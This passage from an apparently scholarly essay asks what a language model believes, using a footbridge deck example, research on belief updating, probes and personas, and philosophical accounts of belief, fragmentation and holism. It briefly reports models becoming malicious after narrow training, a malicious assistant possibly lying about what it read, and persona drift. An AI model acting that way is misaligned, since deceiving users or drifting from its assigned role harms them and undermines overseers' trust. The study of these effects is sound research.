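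The formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average, for cases the researchers hadn't used to fit it. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and fitted the formula to average behaviour, so it may work less well for a single conversation. An α above 0 isn't necessarily a mistake, because the tenth example of a psychopath's answers adds less information than the first if it is partly predictable from the other nine.

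Bigelow and colleagues call this a change in the model's belief in a "latent concept". This differs from coming to believe what a psychopath believes. The examples are excellent evidence about what kind of speaker the assistant is in this text, but no evidence that ruthlessness is a good idea. So the model may be updating rationally about which role to play. To find out whether its other beliefs have changed, the researcher could ask it to predict how a ruthless plan would turn out for the people involved, in a task unrelated to the assistant's personality.

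The same paper also used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers associated with the personality to the network's activity. This adds a constant to the log odds. If it added 2 in the example, the model would reach 50% after 4 examples instead of 16. Steering supplies no evidence but can change the answers as much as a dozen examples do, so we can't tell from the size of a change whether evidence caused it.

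Other experiments compare models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. *BayesBench* (Jiang, Efroni and Samanta, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. The larger models were better at accumulating it, and their updates occasionally matched the ideal. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used games with hidden information and found that models could update in an approximately Bayesian way, but got worse at it and changed their beliefs less as the games went on. If the officer's model is similar, a correction at turn 79 might have too little effect. The order of evidence can also matter, since *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) cites earlier work in which models weighted evidence by its position in the context. An ideal reasoner would give T the same probability whether the schedule was on page 3 of the dossier or page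 97, and the researcher could easily check whether the officer's model does.

### Moving without evidence

Now suppose that nothing in the middle of the conversation bears on the deck. A rational reasoner can't expect her confidence to rise over those turns, because if she could foresee the rise she ought to be more confident already. Statisticians call a sequence of probabilities with this property a *martingale*. At every step, the expected later value equals the present one:

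E[probability after *k* more answers | answers so far] = probability now.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether the probability a model gives an answer stays the same, on average, after the model responds. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all of its earlier answers in the context. Suppose the model gives "close the bridge" a probability of 0.7, and this rises to 0.8 after it answers "close". To pass, the probability must fall to about 0.47 after it answers "keep open", since 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.47 is about 0.7. If the probability rises to 0.8 after either answer, the model is drifting.

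The model's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting it with five answers from separate conversations removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues point out that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for passing the test. The test is also lenient in this setting, because a model can pass while treating its own answer as evidence about the bridge. That answer is chosen partly at random and is not evidence, so an ideal reasoner would stay at 0.7 whichever answer came up. A model whose probability rose to 0.8 or fell to 0.47 depending on its answer would still pass.

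This matters in long conversations because the model may have written half of the text. According to *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's earlier answers shift its later confidence, and whether they raise or lower it depends on the model. Unrelated verdicts may also bias its answers. *AMEL* (2026) tested models on the same item after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier evaluations, of which either 90% were "yes" or 90% were "no". A longer history made little difference to the bias. If that held for the footbridge, most of the bias from a run of "no" answers about railings would appear within a few turns, and it would be no worse at turn 80 than at turn 10.

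### The user's words and the user's doubts

Users also push back, and their messages often combine an attitude with information. "No, it's steel" contradicts the model and offers another answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated attitude from information, mainly in small open models answering short factual questions. The user asked again, agreed, challenged the answer without giving another, or gave a specific right or wrong answer.

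Most of the effect came from the answer the user supplied. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many mistakes as asking again or agreeing did, and supplying a plausible wrong one turned many correct answers into mistakes. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", the answers became unstable but no more accurate. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, 81 errors remained after it was asked again. Repeating the question further fixed two of them, starting a fresh conversation fixed none, and supplying the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. The fresh conversation probably didn't help because the errors came from training.

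Tran's results are compatible with rational updating, since what a user says is usually some evidence. They are also compatible with copying, since Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B usually repeated the user's answer word for word when they corrected a mistake. To test whether the model believes the new answer, the researcher could ask a question that depends on that answer without mentioning it. If the officer says that the deck is steel, a model that has changed its belief should stop recommending wood preservative, while one that is only repeating her word might keep recommending it.

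Tran also took four measures of confidence from the same conversations, and they disagreed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy was rising. The probability it gave to the words of its answer often rose on the same turns. The probability it gave to "true" when asked to judge its own answer hardly changed, except when the user argued for a wrong answer. A probe fitted to the first answers rose both when the model corrected a mistake and when it stuck to one. On four other models, the probe result didn't hold for new questions. Tran argues that these measures can't all be estimates of a single level of confidence. Their disagreement is a reason not to infer drift from one measure alone, especially stated confidence. It doesn't refute Smolin and Wilder, whose single hidden number worked best for much stronger models and came from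 reports and decisions rather than network activity.

### When a probe changes sides

So far the evidence has come mostly from what models output. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked inside Gemma 3 27B with linear probes. As it processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

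score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

The *h*s are the network's numbers. The researchers chose the probe's *w*s and *b* so that true answers score high and false answers score low. They showed the model each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the *h*s as it processed that last word. This let them score both answers, regardless of which one the model would have given.

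In a simplified example, a layer has only two numbers, and a probe with weights 2 and −1 computes a score by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. If the true answer produces the numbers 3 and 1, its score is 5. If the false answer produces 1 and 4, its score is −2. The margin, which is the true answer's score minus the false answer's, is 7. If later in the conversation the true answer produces 1 and 3 and the false answer produces 2 and 1, the scores are −1 and 3, and the margin is −4. The probe's weights are the same, so the network's activity must have changed.

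This happened as soon as the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every correct answer. After a few examples, the model answered 11.8% of general factual questions correctly, down from 99.0%, and the margin became negative. Presumably nobody would say that the model believed the Earth was bigger than the Sun. The probe was probably detecting the answer the conversation called for, which in ordinary conversations is the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe to examples from both ordinary conversations and opposite day, labelled by what was true. To do well on both, the probe had to rely on a signal that stayed the same when the instructions reversed the answers.

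They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but turned negative for questions about each conversation's topic. Gemma's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell only to 95.0% on general questions, but from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on questions about what it was, such as whether it was a language model, fell from 90.0% to 63.3%. The chakra case is the clearer of the two because the right answers to questions about a model's consciousness are disputed.

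Holding the consciousness conversation live with Gemma gave similar results, so it made little difference whether the model had produced the words itself. The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version and small in a 4-billion-parameter one.

The best clue to what had changed is a third script, in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores went back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Someone who has heard both sides should hold about the same view whoever spoke last, so this is poor evidence of belief revision. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing each role in turn. That seems right for the argument, but it is less certain for the chakra conversation, where the scores moved in one direction throughout. When the user added a final turn saying that this had been an evaluation and asking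 for a critique, the margin recovered a good deal, though it stayed below zero. The new instruction may have changed the model's role, but being told about an evaluation is also some evidence that the earlier claims were unreliable.

Fiction had much less effect. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the probe's scores for related questions barely changed. A story about a language model that became conscious, with the same name as the model under test, changed the scores somewhat more. So having a claim in the context isn't enough to change the scores much. To learn about a case like the officer's dossier, we would need to measure the margin for the same false claims in a document that looks reliable, and compare it with the margin for true claims from that document.

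The probe is another source of doubt. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a direction in the network that corresponds to truth in short conversations may not mean the same thing in long ones. They read the scores after the answer was in place, so they can't say that the representation caused the answer. In a separate experiment, they steered the network before it answered, in a direction that normally made it say "yes" more often but made it say "no" more often after the chakra conversation.

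### Playing Darwin without believing him

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, got a different result. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and used probes to score false claims that each figure would have accepted, such as "light travels through an invisible aether". Instructions or up to 32 example exchanges changed what the model said, but had little effect on its internal representation of these claims. However, the claims scored slightly better than false claims on similar topics that the figure would have rejected.

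They also tested behaviour by inserting a claim into the conversation as if the model had made it, then asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models trained on 300 answers in the character's voice stood by the period's false beliefs only 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for truths that people of the period accepted. The models often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character. They reasoned from the false beliefs in later tasks 34.5% of the time. A more thorough method, which trained the model on the character's worldview and on self-descriptions in the character's voice, raised the rate of standing by false beliefs to 62.3% and the rate of reasoning from them to 70.1%. Probe scores also rose somewhat. The tests can therefore detect a deeper change when there is one.

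The probe results reversed in one paper and hardly changed in the other. Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own answers. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they put the claims in the model's turn. The chakra conversation may work differently because it leads the model to its position step by step, and because some of the claims are about the model itself. Running both kinds of probe on the same conversation, and then challenging the model about chakras, would help explain the difference.

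Role changes may also be less likely in some conversations than in others. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews research on *persona drift*, in which a model gradually moves away from the personality its developer gave it. One study found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. Another found drift particularly in conversations where the model reflects on itself or the user is vulnerable. An eighty-turn conversation about railings and a grant application doesn't seem especially likely to cause drift.

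### What moved the credence in T?

The researcher can apply these methods to the officer's conversation by changing the middle turns and measuring the probability of T at the end. With the same invented figures as before, a model that starts at 0.87 and updates only on evidence should end up as follows.

| Between turn 1 and turn 80 | Probability of T at turn 80 |
|---|---|
| The officer discusses only drainage and railings | 0.87 |
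| She keeps saying "the timber deck", quoting the schedule | 0.87 |
| She adds a contractor's note about welding the deck, 50 times as likely if the deck is steel | 0.12 |

If the probability rose in the first case, that would be drift. If it rose in the second, the model would be counting the schedule more than once, unless it had reason to think the officer had seen the deck herself. If it stayed high in the third, the model would be giving the new evidence too little weight, as the models did late in the strategic games.

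If the probability rises to 0.97 in the first case, the researcher could start a new conversation with all of the officer's documents but none of the chat. If the probability is 0.87 there, the chat caused the rise. She could then restore the chat but rewrite the model's own turns, which is possible because replayed text works much like live text. One version would keep the content of the earlier answers but remove the confident inspector's manner. Another would keep the manner but replace "the timber deck" with "the deck". If changing the manner brought the probability back to 0.87, the model had probably taken on a role. If removing the word "timber" did so, the model had been treating its own repetition of T as evidence.

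## Whether the model, the conversation or the character holds the belief

The officer's colleague opens a fresh conversation with the same language model and pastes in only the builder's invoice, which lists steel plates for the deck. She asks whether the deck is timber, and the model answers no. The same model answers yes in the officer's conversation, where the context includes the faulty dossier.

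Whether this is a contradiction depends on how many believers there are. If there is only one, Hintikka's rule requires T to be both true and false in every world compatible with its beliefs. No such world exists, so *B* is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so this believer would believe every proposition, including that the deck is made of glass. If there are two believers, each has its own *B*, and they can disagree without either contradicting itself, as two engineers might after reading different papers.

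In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the individuation problem, meaning the problem of saying which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They point out that it arises even for people who regard a model's mental states as a useful fiction, because they still have to decide what the fiction is about.

### The trained model

When people say what "the model" believes, they seem to mean the network with its trained weights. This meaning works well for R. We can expect the model to warn in both conversations that an untreated timber deck will rot, because both draw on the same weights, and we can predict the same warning in future conversations.

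Attributing T to the model works badly. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons Chalmers gives for denying that the model is what we talk to. A model is an abstract mathematical function, which need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation. And it behaves so differently across conversations that no coherent description fits all of them. The last reason is the most serious for an interpretationist, because if we attribute T to the model we mispredict the colleague's conversation, and if we attribute the denial of T we mispredict the officer's.

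A defender could say that the model believes a deck is probably timber if the only record lists it as timber. This conditional belief fits both conversations, but it is about how to read records, not about this deck.

The computers that run the model are no better a candidate for the believer. A platform may process one conversation on servers in several cities, and a single server may process many conversations at once. If the servers held the beliefs, the officer's conversation would have several believers, each of which also took part in strangers' conversations. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks the search for a physical location reaches a dead end. That seems right, but we can count believers without locating them, just as we can count bank accounts.

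### The conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls them quasi-agents because they have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. In his view, they are real even though they are virtual. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* retells his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world, yet a customer can put a book in it and find the book there later.

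This idea has two versions. A *conversation instance* is one model running one conversation. A *thread* is a series of instances, each continuing the conversation from the one before, even if the platform switches models. Chalmers prefers threads. If the platform moved the officer to a larger model at turn 50, he would count one believer throughout, while on the instance view there would be two.

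Goldstein and Lederman reach a similar position from interpretationism. They look for whatever we can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, Goldstein writes that each conversation with a model is its own agent, and that much talk of personas comes from a misguided attempt to find one set of beliefs for the whole model. On this view, one agent believes T and another denies it, so neither contradicts itself.

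The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the written record lasts through a conversation. Each step is a separate processing event, perhaps in a different data centre, and he considers the lasting conversation partner an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the steps have much richer connections, because the network saves numbers as it processes each token and attention can use them later. When Llama 3 70B reaches its 101st token, it can draw on the previous 100 through 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

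Some of the numbers inside the network work like a plan. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", researchers found a representation of "rabbit" in the network before the new line began, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. A transcript that stopped at "His hunger", the start of the new line, would not contain this plan.

However, when a conversation moves to another server, the platform usually discards the saved numbers and computes them again from the transcript. Because the weights are the same, the results are nearly identical. Birch could therefore reply that only the transcript and the weights last, but even these provide more continuity than two doctors have when they share a patient's notes. Keeling and Street (2026) make this point in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* by imagining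 that the second doctor is a functional duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions. They think the two doctors would then be psychologically continuous.

Switching to a different model is a harder case, because the new weights produce different numbers from the same text and might lead to a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour instances over threads. The choice makes little practical difference for T, since the new model reads the same schedule and will probably draw the same conclusion. But if the old model had begun to suspect a mistake without writing it down, the new model might not share that suspicion.

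### The persona

A conversation may also be too large a unit, because a model can change character partway through. Beckmann and Butlin define a *persona* as a stable profile of dispositions that can recur across conversations and that we can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The clearest example is the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be.

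Some evidence suggests that personas correspond to something inside the network. In one study, researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the network's activity for each role. The activity consists of thousands of numbers, but four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 8 and 19 in the other two models. In all three, the most important direction separated roles like teacher and librarian from roles like ghost and demon. Other researchers trained models on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and the models became malicious on unrelated topics too, as though the training had brought out a whole character.

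Beckmann and Butlin suggest that models tend to settle into a few such characters. Besides the assistant and the malicious one, they tentatively include "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some users say they have met through long conversations. They develop two views of belief from this idea.

On the *instance-persona* view, a mind lasts as long as one persona is active in one conversation. If the assistant turned into Aura at turn 50, Aura would be a new believer. This view keeps each believer coherent, since the assistant and Aura have different values and different opinions about what they are. The main difficulty is that Aura could still use everything from the first 50 turns, including T, so the new mind would begin with access to another mind's past. We also don't usually say that someone becomes a new person when their personality changes. The railway worker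 Phineas Gage had a very different personality after an iron rod went through his brain, but most of us think he was the same person.

Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had taken on a persona called Aura. Without changing the text, they edited the numbers saved for the model's own earlier words, shifting them by about 15% along the direction that separates the assistant from other roles. When they then asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a language model. The persona therefore seems to persist partly through the numbers saved for the model's earlier words. Beckmann and Butlin describe the result as preliminary, and it comes from one model and one conversation.

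On the *model-persona* view, a mind is the machinery in a model that produces a certain persona, in every conversation where that persona appears. This fits the reaction of a user who loses her account, brings out the same Aura in a new conversation and feels she has found a friend again. But it also means the officer and her colleague are talking to the same assistant, which believes both T and its denial. Beckmann and Butlin answer that such a mind has many independent branches, and that holding different beliefs on different branches is no stranger than a person holding different beliefs at different times.

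This answer removes the contradiction by attributing T to the mind on one branch and the denial of T to the mind on another. But the branches are stretches of conversation, so we still have to know which conversation the assistant is in to predict what it will say about the deck.

The persona is a poor guide to T, because a malicious assistant would read the schedule much as a helpful one does, though it might lie about what it had read. Beckmann and Butlin cite the probe experiments by Lampinen and colleagues as evidence that what a network represents as true depends on the persona. But in the replayed conversations the scores reversed only on the topic under discussion, so the conversation could explain the change just as well as a persona could. The confident bridge inspector in the previous section is probably not a persona in this sense, since Beckmann and Butlin, citing results from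 Sturgeon and colleagues, treat a character such as Darwin as a shallower role.

### The character as a pattern in the conversation

Keeling and Street think the character emerges from the exchange between the user and the model, as each keeps predicting what the other will do, so they think it is a mistake to look for the character inside the network. They borrow Dennett's idea of a *real pattern*, which lets us describe data more briefly than by listing every detail. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell of a grid switches on or off according to simple rules, and a shape called a glider seems to crawl across the grid. We can predict where the glider will be next without calculating the state of every cell. In the same way, we can predict a character's replies from its beliefs without calculating what the network does.

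This standard could count too many things as believers. When Roberta plays a ruthless queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, the other players can predict the queen's next order from what the queen believes and wants. But they can predict it at least as well from what Roberta believes and wants, since she knows what such a queen would do and wants the game to continue. Roberta's beliefs and desires also help explain what she does when she stops playing to argue about the rules. Keeling and Street conclude that the queen is not a mind in addition to Roberta's. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, isn't a mind either, since attributing thoughts to the ball doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

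A chatbot's character differs from Wilson because its replies can show that a prediction was wrong. Keeling and Street say it also differs from the queen because there is no player behind it. Several models may contribute to one character, and outside a chat, a trained model often produces text that we can't make sense of in psychological terms.

The claim that there is no player is less convincing for some characters than for others. The models that Sturgeon and colleagues trained to answer as figures such as Darwin often withdrew a false belief, such as one in the aether, when challenged, while staying in character. This is easier to predict if we suppose that the model doubts the aether while playing Darwin than if we suppose that Darwin is a separate believer. The model's relation to Darwin is then the same as Roberta's to the queen, so by Keeling and Street's standard this Darwin should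 not count as a believer. An example from Anthropic supports the same view. A base model continues a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The model has to represent what both of them believe, but we would not say that it shares Linda's trust in David.

Nothing in the officer's transcript suggests that something behind the assistant holds different views about the deck. So the character and the conversation instance believe the same things, and the theories differ only on when a new believer begins. The table shows what each theory implies.

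| Who holds the belief | A fresh conversation | The platform switches models | The assistant turns into Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Same believer | New believer | Same believer |
| The conversation instance | New | New | Same |
| The thread | New | Same | Same |
| The instance-persona | New | New | New |
| The model-persona | Same, if the persona is the same | New | New |
| The character in the conversation | New | Same, if enough of its character carries over | Probably new |

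Keeling and Street think a character can survive a switch of models because it doesn't belong to any one model. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn.

### One believer with separate compartments

We don't normally divide a person into several believers when she contradicts herself. The philosopher David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. His beliefs were in separate *fragments*, each consistent, so he didn't believe all three together. Different fragments guided him on different occasions. Stalnaker holds a similar view and thinks that one task of reasoning is to bring separate belief states together.

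In terms of possible worlds, such a believer has several sets, *B*1, *B*2 and so on, instead of a single *B*. The model could have one set in which every world has a timber deck and another in which every world has a steel one. Neither set is empty, so it doesn't follow that the model believes everything.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a fragmented believer by specifying which information is available to her for which purposes. For instance, someone may be able to enter her door code at the keypad but not recite it over the phone. On Seth Yalcin's account, belief is relative to a question, which divides the possible worlds into answers. In the four-world example, "What is the deck made of?" puts *w*1 and *w*2 in one group and *w*3 and *w*4 in the other. A believer considering this question can rule out a whole group but can't distinguish between worlds in the same group. If she rules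 out the second group, she believes T relative to that question. She may not have combined this belief with her view on another question, such as whether a welder can work on the deck.

These theories and the view that each conversation is a separate believer make different predictions. Suppose the researcher asks in both conversations whether the contractor should bring wood preservative and whether he can weld a bracket to the deck. If each conversation has one coherent believer, the model should recommend preservative and rule out welding in the officer's conversation, and do the opposite in her colleague's. If it recommends both preservative and welding in the officer's conversation, the beliefs in that conversation may be fragmented, or relative to the question. Adding more conversations or personas would not explain this any better.

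The theories also differ over what happens when someone corrects a mistake. A person who notices that her beliefs about the street and the railway conflict can revise them, and the revision will usually guide her in other situations too. If the researcher pastes the invoice into one copy of the officer's conversation, that copy may stop affirming T, but the others will go on affirming it. She also can't find a question that would get the officer's conversation to use the invoice, unless the platform carries notes between conversations. A person's fragments are rarely so isolated. For T, then, it seems better to treat separate conversations as separate believers, and to use fragments to explain inconsistencies within a single conversation.

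R is different because the conversations share it. If the developers retrained the model so that it no longer accepted R, the warning about rot would disappear from all new conversations. Someone who counts many believers can compare them to people who learned from the same textbook. Their agreement about R isn't independent confirmation, because a mistake in the training data could have misled them all.

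### When one conversation branches

Estimating a latent belief from sixteen answers raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Each answer came with its own reasoning, so if every run of the model is a separate believer, the latent belief describes what sixteen believers have in common. Smolin and Wilder branched conversations to see how much such runs differ.

They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases from each of their three domains. Each model first reasoned about a case, such as how likely a player was to be a werewolf, without having to give a number. They collected five of these reasoning passages for each case and continued each one five times, now asking for a probability. This gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers for each model and domain.

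They then calculated how much of the variation in the answers about a case came from the shared reasoning:

intraclass correlation = variation between branches / (variation between branches + variation within branches).

Variation here means variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The result would be 1 if all five answers in each branch were identical but the branches differed, and about 0 if the reasoning made no difference. The result was typically around 0.5.

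For instance, if the branches' average probabilities and the answers within each branch both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation is 0.5. Two answers from the same branch then typically differ by about 0.14, and two from different branches by about 0.20, so shared reasoning makes the answers only somewhat more alike. The correlation also leaves out differences between cases. If all 25 answers about one patient lay between 5% and 15%, every branch would imply that the patient was probably healthy, even with a correlation of 0.5.

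In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder collected 20 stretches of reasoning, or branches, per case and asked all sixteen questions after each one. As before, they predicted some answers from others, but now they used answers from either the same branch or another branch chosen at random. Answers from another branch usually helped somewhat, but answers from the same branch generally gave better predictions, sometimes substantially better.

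An interpretationist therefore has a reason to attribute beliefs to individual branches, as well as more general tendencies to the model. She also has a reason not to assign a new believer to every answer, even though answers within a branch vary too, partly because the model reasons again before it gives its number. Those believers would fit the data perfectly, but each would last for only one answer, so she could not use its belief to predict anything.

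All the branches in these experiments had the same evidence, whereas the officer's and her colleague's conversations did not, and neither model was among the strongest in the study. The researcher can still use the same design on the footbridge. She could make twenty copies of the officer's conversation at turn 79, have each reason about what the deck is made of, and then ask each about the closure. If all twenty rely on the schedule, she can attribute T to the officer's conversation and expect the next copy to rely on it too. If fifteen rely on it and five conclude that the schedule must be wrong, the conversation up to turn 79 had not determined whether the model would rely on the schedule, and a plain belief in T would describe only some of the continuations.

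## Separating one content from the assumptions around it

The officer's colleague wants to say that the model was right about rot and wrong only about the deck. To do so, she has to keep R, and perhaps C, while leaving out T. *Holists* about belief doubt that a believer's views can be separated so neatly, because they think what a belief is depends on the beliefs around it. If they are right, the model and an engineer who knows that the deck is steel might not share the belief that the bridge should close, even if both write that it should.

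### Why a belief might need neighbours

One argument for holism starts from evidence. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that experience tests our statements as a group rather than one by one. Suppose the officer reports that a magnet stuck to the deck. A model that believes T could give it up, or it could keep T and suggest that the magnet had stuck to a bolt. Quine thought that we could keep any statement if we changed enough of the others, although we usually try to change as little as possible.

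By itself, this is a claim about how we test beliefs, and T could still have a definite content. To get holism about content, we have to add a theory on which a statement's meaning consists in the experiences that would count for or against it. On that theory, if experience can test only large groups of statements, only large groups have meanings of their own. Someone who rejects the theory can accept Quine's point about evidence without being a holist about content.

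Donald Davidson reached holism by asking how we decide what someone believes. He discussed a dog that chases a cat towards an oak and barks up at it because the dog did not see the cat swerve into a maple. We would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson could not see what would settle whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. He also doubted that the dog could think of anything as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and that they burn. He thought that no particular belief of this kind is required, but that a creature with none of them has no thoughts about trees.

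A language model passes this test more easily than a dog. The officer can ask it whether timber floats, burns or swells in the rain, and sensible answers are a reason to think T is about timber. Davidson also held that most of a believer's beliefs must be true, because otherwise we could not tell what the false ones were about. He expected a particular mistake to have an explanation, and the faulty schedule explains this one.

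In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983), Stephen Stich recalls Mrs T, a woman who had worked for his family and who lost almost all of the beliefs surrounding one she had often expressed. The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and she often talked about it. In her seventies her memory began to fail. A few weeks before she died, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she herself had died. Nearly everyone Stich asked thought she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

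Stich used the case against theories that identify a belief by what it would cause in combination with other mental states. Suppose her illness erased most of her memories but left this one unchanged. If she regained the others, she would again conclude that McKinley was dead. Her memory still has the same potential effects, so these theories count it as the same belief. Stich made the same point with a man, Paul, who somehow acquires a single sentence from a future science about hydrogen. He may utter it, but it seems wrong to say he shares a belief with the scientists who understand it.

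These judgements about how we ordinarily use the word "believe" are open to challenge. Claire Hewson reports empirical evidence that the everyday concept of belief is narrower than Stich claimed. If "narrow" means depending only on what is inside the believer's head, Stich's verdict on Mrs T might still hold, because the beliefs she had lost were in her head too.

### How much the surroundings may vary

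A program that could produce the sentence "The timber deck will rot", but nothing else about rot, would be like Mrs T. But the officer's model and the engineer agree on thousands of things about decks, winters and bridges. A holist who denies that they share C must say that even a small difference in surrounding belief changes the content. That would make disagreement very hard to describe. When the engineer says that the deck isn't timber, she would not be denying what the model believes, because she would mean something slightly different by "timber". Nor could anyone change their mind about a claim, because the change in their beliefs would turn it into a different claim.

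Stich avoids this by making sameness of belief a matter of degree. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, he proposes that when we say someone believes something, we mean they are in a state similar to the one that would normally lead us to say it ourselves. On this view, Mrs T's state gradually became less like ours, so there was no particular day on which she stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated.

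How similar two beliefs have to be to count as the same depends on why we are asking. Stich imagines the producers of a quiz show choosing a question for a little girl called Alice. One suggests asking what E equals in Einstein's equation, and the other objects that she knows it is mc². In that setting, it seems fine to say she knows this. But if Alice needed the equation to solve a problem, we would be inclined to say that she doesn't really believe it, because she has no idea what it means.

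We can also compare beliefs one concept at a time. Boris and Marie both say that abstract art is bourgeois. If they have similar beliefs about what is bourgeois but different ones about abstract art, we may count them as agreeing in a conversation about class and disagreeing in one about painting. Similarly, whether we should say that the model agrees with an engineer who wants the bridge closed because its foundations are weak depends on what the officer is deciding. It is natural to say that they agree if she is deciding whether to put up a barrier, but this would mislead her if she is deciding what to repair, because their reasons then matter more.

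Stalnaker gives a version of this idea in terms of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a child who has learned to say "Daddy is a doctor". At first she can rule out only some of the worlds in which her father is not a doctor, perhaps those in which he drives a bus. As she learns what doctors do, she rules out more of them. In between, we can say that she half believes her father is a doctor.

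The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* explains why similarity is hard to use. A strict holist has to deny that a married couple mean the same thing by "mammal" and "pet", and so can't say that their beliefs about cats are similar because they both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. Some sets of beliefs may also have little in common. Someone who has never been to Omaha but knows its name may share hardly any beliefs about the city with a person who grew up there.

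Another reply divides meaning into two parts. One is the role a word plays in a person's thinking, which may vary with everything else they believe. The other is what the word refers to and when sentences containing it are true. On this view, C has the same truth conditions for the model and the engineer, however different their reasons are, so they can agree or disagree about it. Treating contents as sets of possible worlds captures only the second part. Critics ask what links a word's role to its reference. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked why a word could not play the role that "water" plays in our thinking while referring to the number four.

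Akeel Bilgrami replies that only a few beliefs matter in any one conversation. If someone offers you sugar with your coffee, it matters that you both believe sugar is sweet, but not what either of you believes about the sugar trade. When people disagree about something relevant, Bilgrami can leave the disputed belief out of the shared content, but then the content may no longer explain what they do. If we left out T because the engineer disputes it, we would remove the belief that explains the model's advice.

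Other holists say that a community fixes what words mean, or that meaning depends on the inferences people ought to make rather than the ones they do make. On either view, the model and the engineer could mean the same thing by "timber" despite their disagreement. Part of the problem recurs on the community view, because experts also change their minds, and each time they did, the meaning of their terms would change.

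All of these replies have drawbacks, but we don't have to choose between them to reject the extreme view that two people can share a belief only if their surrounding beliefs all match. In practice, we attribute the same belief to people whose other beliefs differ a good deal. So the engineer can believe C without T. But the colleague still needs an account of what remains of this model's view when she removes T from it.

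### Taking one content away from another

Philosophers call this operation *logical subtraction*. The best-known example comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked what is left if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. Stephen Yablo's *Semantic Arithmetic* discusses why this question is so hard to answer, and his book *Aboutness* (2014) develops the idea further. In a review of the book, Adam Morton wrote that one of its closing remarks best expressed its main theme: "truths come to us wrapped in larger falsehoods". The colleague sees the model's answer this way, as a truth wrapped in a larger falsehood.

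Subtracting a claim leaves open whether it is true, so it is different from denying the claim. We might describe attempted murder as murder without the death. If we added "nobody died" to "it was a murder", we would get a contradiction, so we first have to remove the requirement that somebody died. In the same way, subtracting T from the model's answer should leave open what the deck is made of.

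Some subtractions are easy. Subtracting "snow is cold" from "snow is cold and white" leaves "snow is white". Similarly, in the footbridge example, subtracting "the deck is timber" from "the deck is timber and untreated" leaves "the deck is untreated", provided that "timber" covers both treated and untreated boards.

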